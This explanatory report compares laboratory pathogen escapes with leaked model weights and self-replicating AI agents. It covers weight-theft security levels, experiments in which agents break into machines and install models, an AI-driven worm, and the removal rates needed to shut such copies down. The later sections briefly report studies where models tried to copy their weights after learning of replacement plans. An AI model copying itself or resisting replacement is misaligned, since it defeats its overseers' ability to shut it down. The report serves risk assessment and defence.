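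Foot-and-mouth disease reached farms in Surrey in the summer of 2007 from the Pirbright site, where a government institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. Dhawan and colleagues report that a damaged pipe leaked contaminated waste water into the ground. Vehicles then carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated, so investigators could quickly trace it to the site, although the institute and the company blamed each other.

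Vets had powers over cattle that doctors do not have over people. They banned animal movements and culled 1,578 animals, of which 278 were infected. Even so, they nearly lost track of the virus. After finding two infected farms in August, officials decided the outbreak was over and lifted the restrictions. The virus reappeared in September and infected six more premises. Surveillance had missed an infected farm that linked the two clusters. The outbreak cost about £200 million, much of which might have been avoided if the search had gone on longer.

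Some escapes end because the pathogen barely passes between people. Anthrax spores from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and waste gas from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected more than 10,000 with *Brucella* bacteria in 2019. In both cases R among people was close to zero. Nobody needed to break a chain of infection, but that was little comfort to those downwind. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to cases in the community. This does not mean that 80% of escapes spread to the public, since many of those that stayed within the staff probably went unreported. (How often laboratories have accidents at all is a separate question, for the section on whether reliability can be shown before the first failure.)

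### Escapes that nobody stopped

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China, and it soon spread to the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. H1N1 had disappeared from people about 20 years earlier. The 1977 virus was very similar to strains from around 1950, although 27 years of circulation among people should have changed it a great deal. People born before the late 1950s had often been exposed to a similar virus, so most of the illness was mild and among the young. Estimates of the deaths vary widely.

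The obvious explanation is that somebody had kept the virus in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to a laboratory accident, probably during work on a live vaccine. They point out that many samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait vaccine researchers select for. They add that an outbreak of a different H1N1 virus at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in such vaccines. *Preparation for the next pandemic* leaves open the possibility that the virus did not leak from a laboratory but spread from volunteers who were given it in a vaccine trial. In that case, researchers took it out of containment on purpose, believing it too weak to cause trouble.

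Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident, and some scientists proposed that the virus had a natural origin and had remained unchanged in an animal. A 2006 paper seemed to support this with samples from Siberian lakes, but critics later showed that the virus in those samples had come from a laboratory.

A lack of genetic change is strong but perhaps not conclusive evidence that a virus was kept in storage. Dhawan and colleagues also describe a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, which caused at least 100,000 human cases. The virus matched a strain that laboratories used for diagnostic tests. A nearly identical virus turned up between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it, and it had changed about ten times more slowly than expected. Some of the scientists who had suspected a laboratory escape reconsidered.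 Nobody has found a natural mechanism that would have slowed genetic change in the 1977 influenza virus in this way, but nobody has identified a freezer it came from either. So Dhawan and colleagues are too confident when they list 1977 among historically confirmed laboratory outbreaks, even if some kind of human release is by far the most likely explanation.

No health service came close to containing this virus. It circulated every few winters for about 32 years, until a new H1N1 virus from pigs caused a pandemic in 2009 and displaced it.

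Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus escaped from a closely watched trial in 1995. Australian government scientists were testing it in quarantined pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, as a way to control wild rabbits. The virus spread outside the pens and reached the mainland in October, probably carried by flies. Efforts to stop it there failed. Within weeks it was killing rabbits hundreds of kilometres away, and within about two months it had killed an estimated 10 million.

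The scientists knew what the virus was and where it had come from, so they did not face the main problem in Merler's simulation, an undetected escape. But they couldn't isolate wild rabbits or trace a fly's contacts. The virus is still in Australia, and in 1996 the government approved its use against rabbits across the country.

Many farmers and ecologists were pleased, because rabbits strip pasture and native plants. The escape was irreversible but, at least from their point of view, not a catastrophe. The trials were meant to help the government decide whether to release the virus, and the escape took away that choice. By the time the government decided, the virus had been out for nearly a year.

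### The withdrawal of type 2 polio vaccine

Health agencies have also tried to stop the spread of a virus that they had distributed themselves. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened viruses, which multiply in a vaccinated child's gut and can spread to other people. This often helps by immunising other children. But where too few children are immune, the weakened virus can keep spreading for a year or more and regain its ability to paralyse.

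The last natural case of type 2 polio, one of three types, was in 1999, so by 2015 the type 2 part of the oral vaccine was causing paralysis without preventing any natural disease. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within about two weeks to an oral vaccine without it and destroyed the old stock. The planners expected some vaccine-derived outbreaks to follow, and expected to stop them with a reserve of type 2 vaccine until the virus died out everywhere.

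Collecting the vials went fairly well, but removing the virus from people's intestines was much harder. Roughly one type 2 infection in 2,000 causes paralysis, so a chain of infection can pass through thousands of people before a doctor sees a case. Fraser and colleagues' θ is therefore close to 100%. Meanwhile, every child born after the switch lacked gut immunity to type 2, because the injected vaccine that replaced the oral type 2 vaccine protects against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from spreading. As a result, R was rising in the places where some virus remained.

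The response could also make the problem worse, because health workers had to give children more live type 2 vaccine to end an outbreak. This worked if they reached nearly every child, but if they reached only half, they had introduced more vaccine virus into a population where it could spread. Since 2021 they have mostly used a redesigned vaccine whose virus is much less likely to regain its strength, though it occasionally has.

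The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that led the switch, commissioned a formal evaluation. The draft, published in 2024, called the switch an "unqualified failure". By its count, type 2 vaccine-derived virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children since 2016, and responding to the outbreaks had cost over $1.8 billion. The evaluators blamed shortages of the injected vaccine and campaigns that were too late, too small and too poor in quality.

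The number of paralysed children peaked at more than 1,000 in 2020, then fell to about 400 in 2023 and about 300 in 2024. At one paralysis per 2,000 infections, 300 cases would mean about 600,000 infections in a year. So the recall was far from complete eight years after it began, even though the organisers had chosen the date, had a vaccine, and knew exactly what they were looking for. Responders to an unplanned escape might have a vaccine, but they would not have the other two advantages.

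Keeping the old vaccine would not necessarily have been better. It would have continued to paralyse some children every year, and countries would have had to give it up eventually. The failure was in the timing and follow-through of the switch, and a more thorough vaccination campaign beforehand might have left much less virus to eliminate.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

Even a pathogen that has spread to most of the world can sometimes be eliminated from nature, as people have done with two widespread viruses. WHO committed to eradicating smallpox in 1959 and intensified its campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected at least 10 million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

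Smallpox was about as easy to eradicate as a human virus can be. It infected only people, so it could not persist in animals. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and survivors were immune. One dose of a cheap vaccine protected for years and left a scar, so health workers could see who had received it. The later campaign focused on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, rather than vaccinating whole countries. Even so, eradication took 18 years from the first commitment, and the work began more than 160 years after the vaccine was invented.

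Rinderpest, a cattle plague, took longer to stop. It entered the Horn of Africa with imported cattle in the late 1880s, and within about ten years it had killed most of the cattle in large parts of eastern and southern Africa. Many people who depended on those herds starved. A vaccination campaign in the 1960s and 1970s nearly cleared the disease from the continent, but governments then relaxed their efforts, and it returned in a severe epidemic in the early 1980s. A renewed campaign eliminated it with a vaccine that survived better in the heat. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the international animal health authorities declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

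Eradicating rinderpest from Africa took more than 110 years from the virus's arrival, and most of the harm came in the first ten. Under the definition used here, its arrival was irreversible in its effects, even though people eventually eradicated the virus.

After eradication, the smallpox virus remained in laboratories, and two still officially hold it, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Siberia. Most countries had stopped routine vaccination by about 1980, so most people alive today have no immunity to it. An escape now would start with a higher R than the one in Birmingham, and the doctors treating it would never have seen a case.

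## Can stolen or leaked model weights be recalled?

Two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus, and WHO inspects both. Nobody could list everyone who holds a model's leaked weights, because a weights file offers searchers few clues for finding copies.

Each copy of the file is exact, so a copy of a copy works as well as the original. Copying also takes little equipment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the size of the largest models in the terabytes, and a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. The drive will eventually fail, but its owner can move the file to a new one first. Unlike a virus, which may grow milder as it spreads, the file stays the same unless somebody alters it.

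Nobody can count the copies either. A website can count downloads but can't track what people do with the file afterwards. A copy that nobody is running could sit on a drive in a drawer for ten years, and searchers who found it might not recognise it. Hosting companies can spot an identical file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, but compressing, encrypting or slightly retraining the model changes the hash.

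Searchers also have no way to tell when they have found every copy. WHO could declare the Beijing SARS outbreak over after enough time without new cases, but no amount of time without a sighting shows that a file is gone. Even if police arrest a thief and seize his drive, they may have only his word that he made no other copy.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LLaMA did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. About a week after the release, somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

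The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. As long as the people online had all the pieces between them, a newcomer could download the whole file.

Users soon also posted the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Vice reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests. Meta did not deny the leak. Boughedda quotes the company's statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

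On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, a shared folder of code (Meta, 2023). Meta alleged that all or most of the many copies other users had made of it also infringed its rights, and GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories. But the original repository held a script that downloaded the weights from somewhere else, so the removal may not have deleted any copies of the weights themselves.

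The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but they did not stop people from sharing it. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had written software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which removed most of the reason to look for the leaked one. The leak was irreversible, as was the rabbit virus's escape in Australia, but neither caused an obvious catastrophe, and no major harm from the leak has come to light.

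### Leaks and thefts since 2023

In 2024 RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked beyond recall, LLaMA, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. A watermark may help a company work out whose copy leaked, but it can't bring the copy back. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the company who had been allowed to have the weights, and so did not need to break into the developer's servers.

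*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count if a leak by an authorised user is not a theft. No theft of a leading company's weights appears to have been confirmed in 2026 either, although people stole access to models.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April a group of users reached the model by guessing where it was located. Despite the headline, this seems to have been a leak of access rather than of the model itself. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes a theft from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In March, attackers stole a key that let programs use a developer's public models, and over three weeks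 they ran up about $600,000 of usage. METR was slow to notice because its own usage was normally high and the key had no spending limit. A developer can cut off a thief's access to its models by cancelling a stolen key, but it has no such control over stolen weights.

A competitor may also be able to copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by training a new model on the old one's answers, which is known as distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, recalling stolen weights would not have helped, because the copying was done from the models' answers.

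The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If each weight theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that five thefts all stayed secret.

### Preventing the first copy

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to seizing the building by military force. It asked about 30 experts which attackers could use each method, then set out five security levels, each adding to the measures in the level below.

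| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

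In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop top-priority operations by leading states. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation.

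A company's best chance of stopping a theft may come while the thief is still copying the weights. Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, it takes more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. Such limits would not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a drive. RAND includes them at SL4, although its experts disagreed about whether they would work and how much they would hinder legitimate use.

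Developers publish little about how well they protect their weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they included early limits on outgoing data and were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers commit to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the threats RAND uses to define SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. In a later report on protecting the research ideas behind models, RAND said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. A commitment doesn't show that the protections work, and outsiders can't tell from any of this which level a company has reached.

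RAND's 2024 report deliberately leaves out how to limit the harm once a model has been stolen.

### Publishing the weights on purpose

A developer that releases an open-weight model chooses the situation that Meta tried to undo in March 2023. Bengio and colleagues conclude that once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the existing copies. Hosting sites can delete a model, which significantly hinders many casual users with bad intentions, but more determined people can get it from someone who has kept a copy. The developer also cannot reliably fix a fault it discovers later, because people who have downloaded the model may never install the update. A company that runs a closed model can update it for everybody at once.

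There is little disagreement that model weights cannot be recalled once they have been stolen or leaked. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle course between open and closed release, says open-weight models come with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international problem because the risks spread irreversibly after release. It calls for tools to trace harmful models to their origin, which would help investigators but not remove the models.

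Unlike theft, publication gives the developer a chance to prepare. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A thief is likely to take a company's best model, for which the developer may have taken none of these precautions.

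Many people want open weights because nobody can take them back. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

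So far, open models have not led to widespread catastrophic misuse. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating this as evidence of safety. It is surely some evidence about the models already published, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones, and a developer that misjudges the risks of its next release will not be able to withdraw it.

### Does a stolen model go out of date?

Losing the weights may matter less than it seems, because better models keep appearing. If anyone can soon download an equally good model, the thief has gained only a head start, and its length depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

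*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, up from three months in its earlier estimate. On hacking tasks, the gap has been narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for leading open models through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found longer lags.

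| | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months (similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025) |

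The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI compares the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap if they run open models through outside companies that make them perform worse. A thief who stole today's best model would probably be ahead of the public for between four months and a year.

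This argument is strong if the worry is commercial, because a company that steals a rival's model to sell cheap copies has to make its money quickly. It is less reassuring about harm, since the model keeps all its abilities as it ages. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 could give the same help in 2036, and people's immune systems will not have improved much by then.

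Hacking is a more favourable case, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses that an older one exploits. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, so an outdated model might still do well against their computers. According to RAND, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

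The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. Once a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, they have a few months before anyone can download a model that does the same. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that a shorter lag leaves them less time. If someone stole the closed model's weights on the day of its release, defenders would have no time to prepare, at least against the thief.

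The argument also depends on developers continuing to publish increasingly capable models. If governments stopped them from releasing dangerous ones, a stolen model would keep its advantage for longer. Otherwise, the theft adds little to the danger, but only because the public will soon have the same abilities. Bengio and colleagues point out that several releases can together add a great deal of risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

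A thief might also use the stolen model to build better ones. Suppose a laboratory that is eight months behind steals the leading model and catches up. If it makes no further progress, it will be eight months behind again after eight months. If it can use the model to advance at two-thirds of the leader's speed, it will take two years to fall that far behind, and if it can match the leader's speed, it won't fall behind at all. This would be hard because the weights don't include the training data, code or ideas used to make them, and training a successor takes a lot of hardware. But a government or a large company might already have most of these, and a stolen model becomes more useful as AI systems contribute more to AI research.

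### The hardware a thief would need

A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in 2024, just to hold the weights. Most people could not run this at home, but several companies rent out such machines by the hour. Compressing the weights can cut the memory needed to about a quarter, with some loss of quality.

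Once the hardware is in place, running a model costs very little compared with training it. RAND estimated the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that models process), or about $7 for a million words. It cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. A thief would probably pay more than RAND's estimate, since companies lower their costs by serving many users on the same chips, but even at ten times the price, a million words would cost about $70.

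A shortage of hardware limits how many copies a thief can run at once. It would be a serious obstacle to running a hundred thousand AI agents, which takes a data centre, but not to getting a few weeks of advice on making a weapon. Hardware also gets cheaper, so more people can afford to run a stolen model as it falls further behind newer ones.

### Lasting without spreading

A leaked weights file doesn't copy itself, so its R is zero if the thief doesn't share it. Unlike the file, a virus with an R of zero disappears within weeks, because each patient recovers or dies. If 1,000 people had SARS and infected nobody else, a health service could be confident of having no cases by the end of the season.

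Suppose 1,000 people have a leaked model, none ever passes it on, and each has a 20% chance of deleting it each year. About 107 copies remain after ten years and 12 after twenty. It takes about 33 years to reach an even chance that every copy is gone. If each holder gives the model to one other person before deleting it, the reproduction number R is 1 and the average number of copies never falls.

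Any one copy of the weights could also restart the spread, as a frozen sample probably did for an influenza strain in 1977. Many older people were already immune to that strain. People have no such protection against a model, though by then they may have better defences against what it can do. Someone would still have to copy and run the file, unless the model could do both itself.

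## Could an AI agent that copies itself be shut down?

Each copy that a self-copying agent installs could install others, so their number could grow without anyone asking for more. Running copies are easier to notice than copies stored on an unplugged drive, because they use hardware and send traffic. People could shut down the whole population by removing copies faster than the remaining ones make more.

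### What the copies would need

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI divided self-copying into four abilities. An agent has to obtain money or other resources, get hold of model weights, install them on suitable hardware, and keep running there for a long time.

If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the weights are the easiest part to get, since anybody can download them. It also needs hardware, which is harder to get. If renting a suitable machine costs $50 a day, a thousand copies would have to earn or steal $50,000 a day to pay companies that could ask who the customer was. An agent that breaks into machines pays no rent, but the owner may notice that an expensive computer has become slow, and can wipe it.

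In 2024, METR analysed what might happen if AI agents acquired resources and evaded shutdown, a threat it called "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier to such agents spreading on a large scale, though its authors disagreed about how much the threat mattered. At the time, no model could carry out every step of rogue replication.

Copies might last longer if they split into groups with separate accounts and hosting, so that finding one group would not lead police to the others. Human criminal networks organised this way are hard to eliminate. But the groups would all run the same model and would tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that found one group might well find the rest.

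Black and colleagues tested five leading models on tasks drawn from the four abilities. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. UK AISI cautions that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't copy itself, but one that can do each separately might still fail to combine them.

### Experiments with the whole sequence

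In March 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves without human help. The researchers had given the systems access to the place where the copy would go, so the systems did not have to break in.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added the step of breaking into another machine. Palisade Research, the group behind the paper, put an agent on one machine and a web application with deliberate security flaws on another, then told the agent to break in and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

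| | Released | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 16 of 48 | 33% |

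These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only about 15% of the 82.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore measures how much better closed models became at breaking into a vulnerable machine and setting up another developer's model on it. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B needed only one data-centre chip to do so.

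Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help. They then stopped the experiment. They had prepared each target and made sure the copies could find it, so the agent never had to search the internet for a suitable target.

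Most attempts failed. In separate tests, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second link in the chain and 6% at the third. An agent with a 6% success rate needs about 17 attempts for each new copy, so its R reaches 1 only if it can make that many before somebody removes it. At the Canadian chain's speed of just under an hour per copy, 17 attempts would take about 15 hours. Real targets would probably take longer to find and break into, and failed attempts might alert somebody.

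A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that used an open-weight model to choose its attacks. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a common kind of security weakness, and let it run for seven days without intervening. Over 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended.

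A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the weaknesses they exploit stops it, but this worm could try other attacks. Most of its copies did not run a model themselves. They sent queries to machines with suitable chips, where the worm had installed the model. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not stop the spread, but defenders who found the few machines running the model could disable many copies at once.

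Going from one machine to about 21 in a week takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. The growth probably slowed as the worm ran out of machines, so the early doublings may have been faster. Doublings could be far slower on the internet, where most machines don't have a deliberately planted weakness. The researchers also chose not to make the worm good at hiding.

### Objections from security experts

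Security specialists have objected that such tests are too easy. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that Palisade had planted the flaws its agents exploited and that nobody had seen a model spread this way in the wild. Both points are correct. Air and colleagues describe their targets as low-difficulty, with one flaw and no defences.

The researchers reply, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that the trend matters more than the current limits. This is a fair point about the ability to install a model, which improved greatly within nine months. The argument is weaker for defended networks, because tests against one undefended application can't show how quickly models are improving against defences.

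The experts Live Science interviewed worried less about an AI system getting out of control on its own than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. The experiments fit that concern fairly well, because people told the agents to copy themselves, as a criminal could. Some evidence suggests that models may also try this without being told to. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half the tested models attempted self-replication under operational pressure, and another in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after encountering plans to replace them.

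If a person is responsible for the copies, removing them all may not end the problem, because that person can start again the next day from a file on their own computer. Stopping the agent then requires finding the person as well.

Developers have given self-copying less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

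### Small models on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether models could copy themselves without using a data centre. It mainly covered internet-connected household devices, which are numerous and often badly secured.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main experiment, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to spread software across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left each device open, so breaking in was trivial.

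GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device. It did not copy itself, and neither did the large models in Palisade's tests of closed models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up over a terabyte, far too much for the devices. Switching off its server would have stopped the spread. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

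Smaller models completed parts of the task. Qwen3.5-9B set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic also divided a 26-billion-weight model among 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, writing a million tokens takes about 30 days. If each attempt at copying took a million tokens, a group of boxes could create at most about one new group a month, and fewer if some attempts failed.

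Dividing a model among devices also makes it fragile. If each box had an 18% chance per day of being switched off or cleaned, a rate taken from a real clean-up discussed below, a group of 15 would lose its first box after about nine hours on average. The model would then stop working unless it had spare copies of each part. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms for over 20 years, says that calling this self-replication is somewhat misleading, partly because a divided model does not behave like a worm or virus.

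Bailey thinks self-replicating models will come, but he expects them to change who does the work more than what attackers can do. The Mirai malware of 2016 already ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to adapt it to each new type of chip. An AI agent could do that work, which would make attacks cheaper. He did not think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly.

Anthropic expects capable models to run on cheap hardware soon. In *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (2026), Gupta reports the company's forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small models carrying their own weights would follow soon after. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Both forecasts depend on models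 getting better at completing the whole replication sequence, which small models still struggle to do.

Large files would help defenders notice the spread. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Uploading it over a home connection at 20 megabits a second takes six hours and uses all of the connection's upload capacity. An agent could send it more slowly to avoid attention, but it would then make fewer copies. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees this trade-off as an advantage for defenders.

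### Agents that rent their model

An agent doesn't have to copy its model's weights, which are large files. It can copy only its instructions and the software that connects a model to its tools, and have each copy send requests to a model that a company runs for paying customers. The copies might pay with money they have earned, or use passwords and access keys stolen from customers.

Such an agent could spread quickly, because its files might take up only a few megabytes and run on almost any computer. But every copy depends on the company that supplies the model. If the company recognises and blocks the agent's requests, ten thousand copies stop working on the same day, even if nobody knows where they are. The files would remain on the infected machines but could do little without a model.

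The company renting out the model has to recognise the agent before it can cut it off. A stolen key makes a copy look like an ordinary customer, and METR's case showed that thieves can use one for three weeks before the victim notices. The agent might also switch to another supplier. Many companies rent out the same open-weight models, so blocking an agent everywhere would take agreement among firms in several countries.

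For an agent that relies on the most capable closed models, there may be only a few suppliers, and each one can refuse service.

### How fast people must remove copies

For copies that do not rent their model, no company can block them all, and people have to remove them one by one or in groups. Whether that works depends on a simple relationship:

R = new copies that each copy makes per day × average days before removal

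The population shrinks only if R is below 1, meaning that the average copy makes less than one new copy before it is removed. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Each copy then makes an average of 0.23 new ones a day, which is less than one every three days because the new copies also copy themselves. At that rate, a copy takes about 4.3 days on average to make another, so people have to remove the average copy in less time than that.

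The last column of this table shows R if people remove 18% of the remaining copies each day, so a copy lasts 5.5 days on average.

| Doubling time without removals | New copies per copy per day | Average copy must be gone within | R with removal at 0.18 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.69 | 1.4 days | 3.8 |
| 3 days | 0.23 | 4.3 days | 1.3 |
| 1 week | 0.10 | 10 days | 0.55 |
| 30 days | 0.02 | 43 days | 0.13 |

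The same effort would eliminate an agent that doubles every week but fail against one that doubles every three days. Slowing the copying helps as much as speeding up removal. If owners repaired half the vulnerable machines and this halved the rate at which each copy made new ones, people could take twice as long to remove each copy.

The later a shutdown starts, the longer it takes. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a single copy becomes about 1,000 in a month. If people then removed copies twice as fast as new ones appeared, the number would take another month to fall back to one. An outbreak that began with one copy might die out by chance before it grew, as many pathogen escapes do.

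A measured growth rate already reflects any removals under way. If copies are doubling every three days even though people are removing some, investigators would need to remove another 23% of the copies each day to stop the growth.

Growth also stops when suitable machines run out. A model that needs a data-centre chip can run on far fewer machines than one that needs only a television box, and the owners of expensive chips usually monitor how they are used. Small models that could run on neglected household devices would be less capable but might be harder to eliminate.

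### The Mirai clean-up

The removal rate of 0.18 a day comes from a campaign against Mirai, which infects household devices such as cameras and routers. In 2016 criminals used infected devices to attack a company that directs internet traffic, and many users in the United States and Europe could not reach Amazon, Reddit or Twitter.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the widely repeated figure that quarantines removed 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. The figure describes 40 household customers of one medium-sized European internet provider, which blocked their access to all but 41 approved websites and told them how to clean their devices. The provider sent another 40 customers only an email and left a control group of 43 uninformed for two weeks. The business customers in the table, who also received no notice, were not part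 of the randomised trial.

| | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time | Equivalent daily removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 0.18 |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 0.10 |
| Not informed | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 0.10 |
| Business customers, not informed | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 0.06 |

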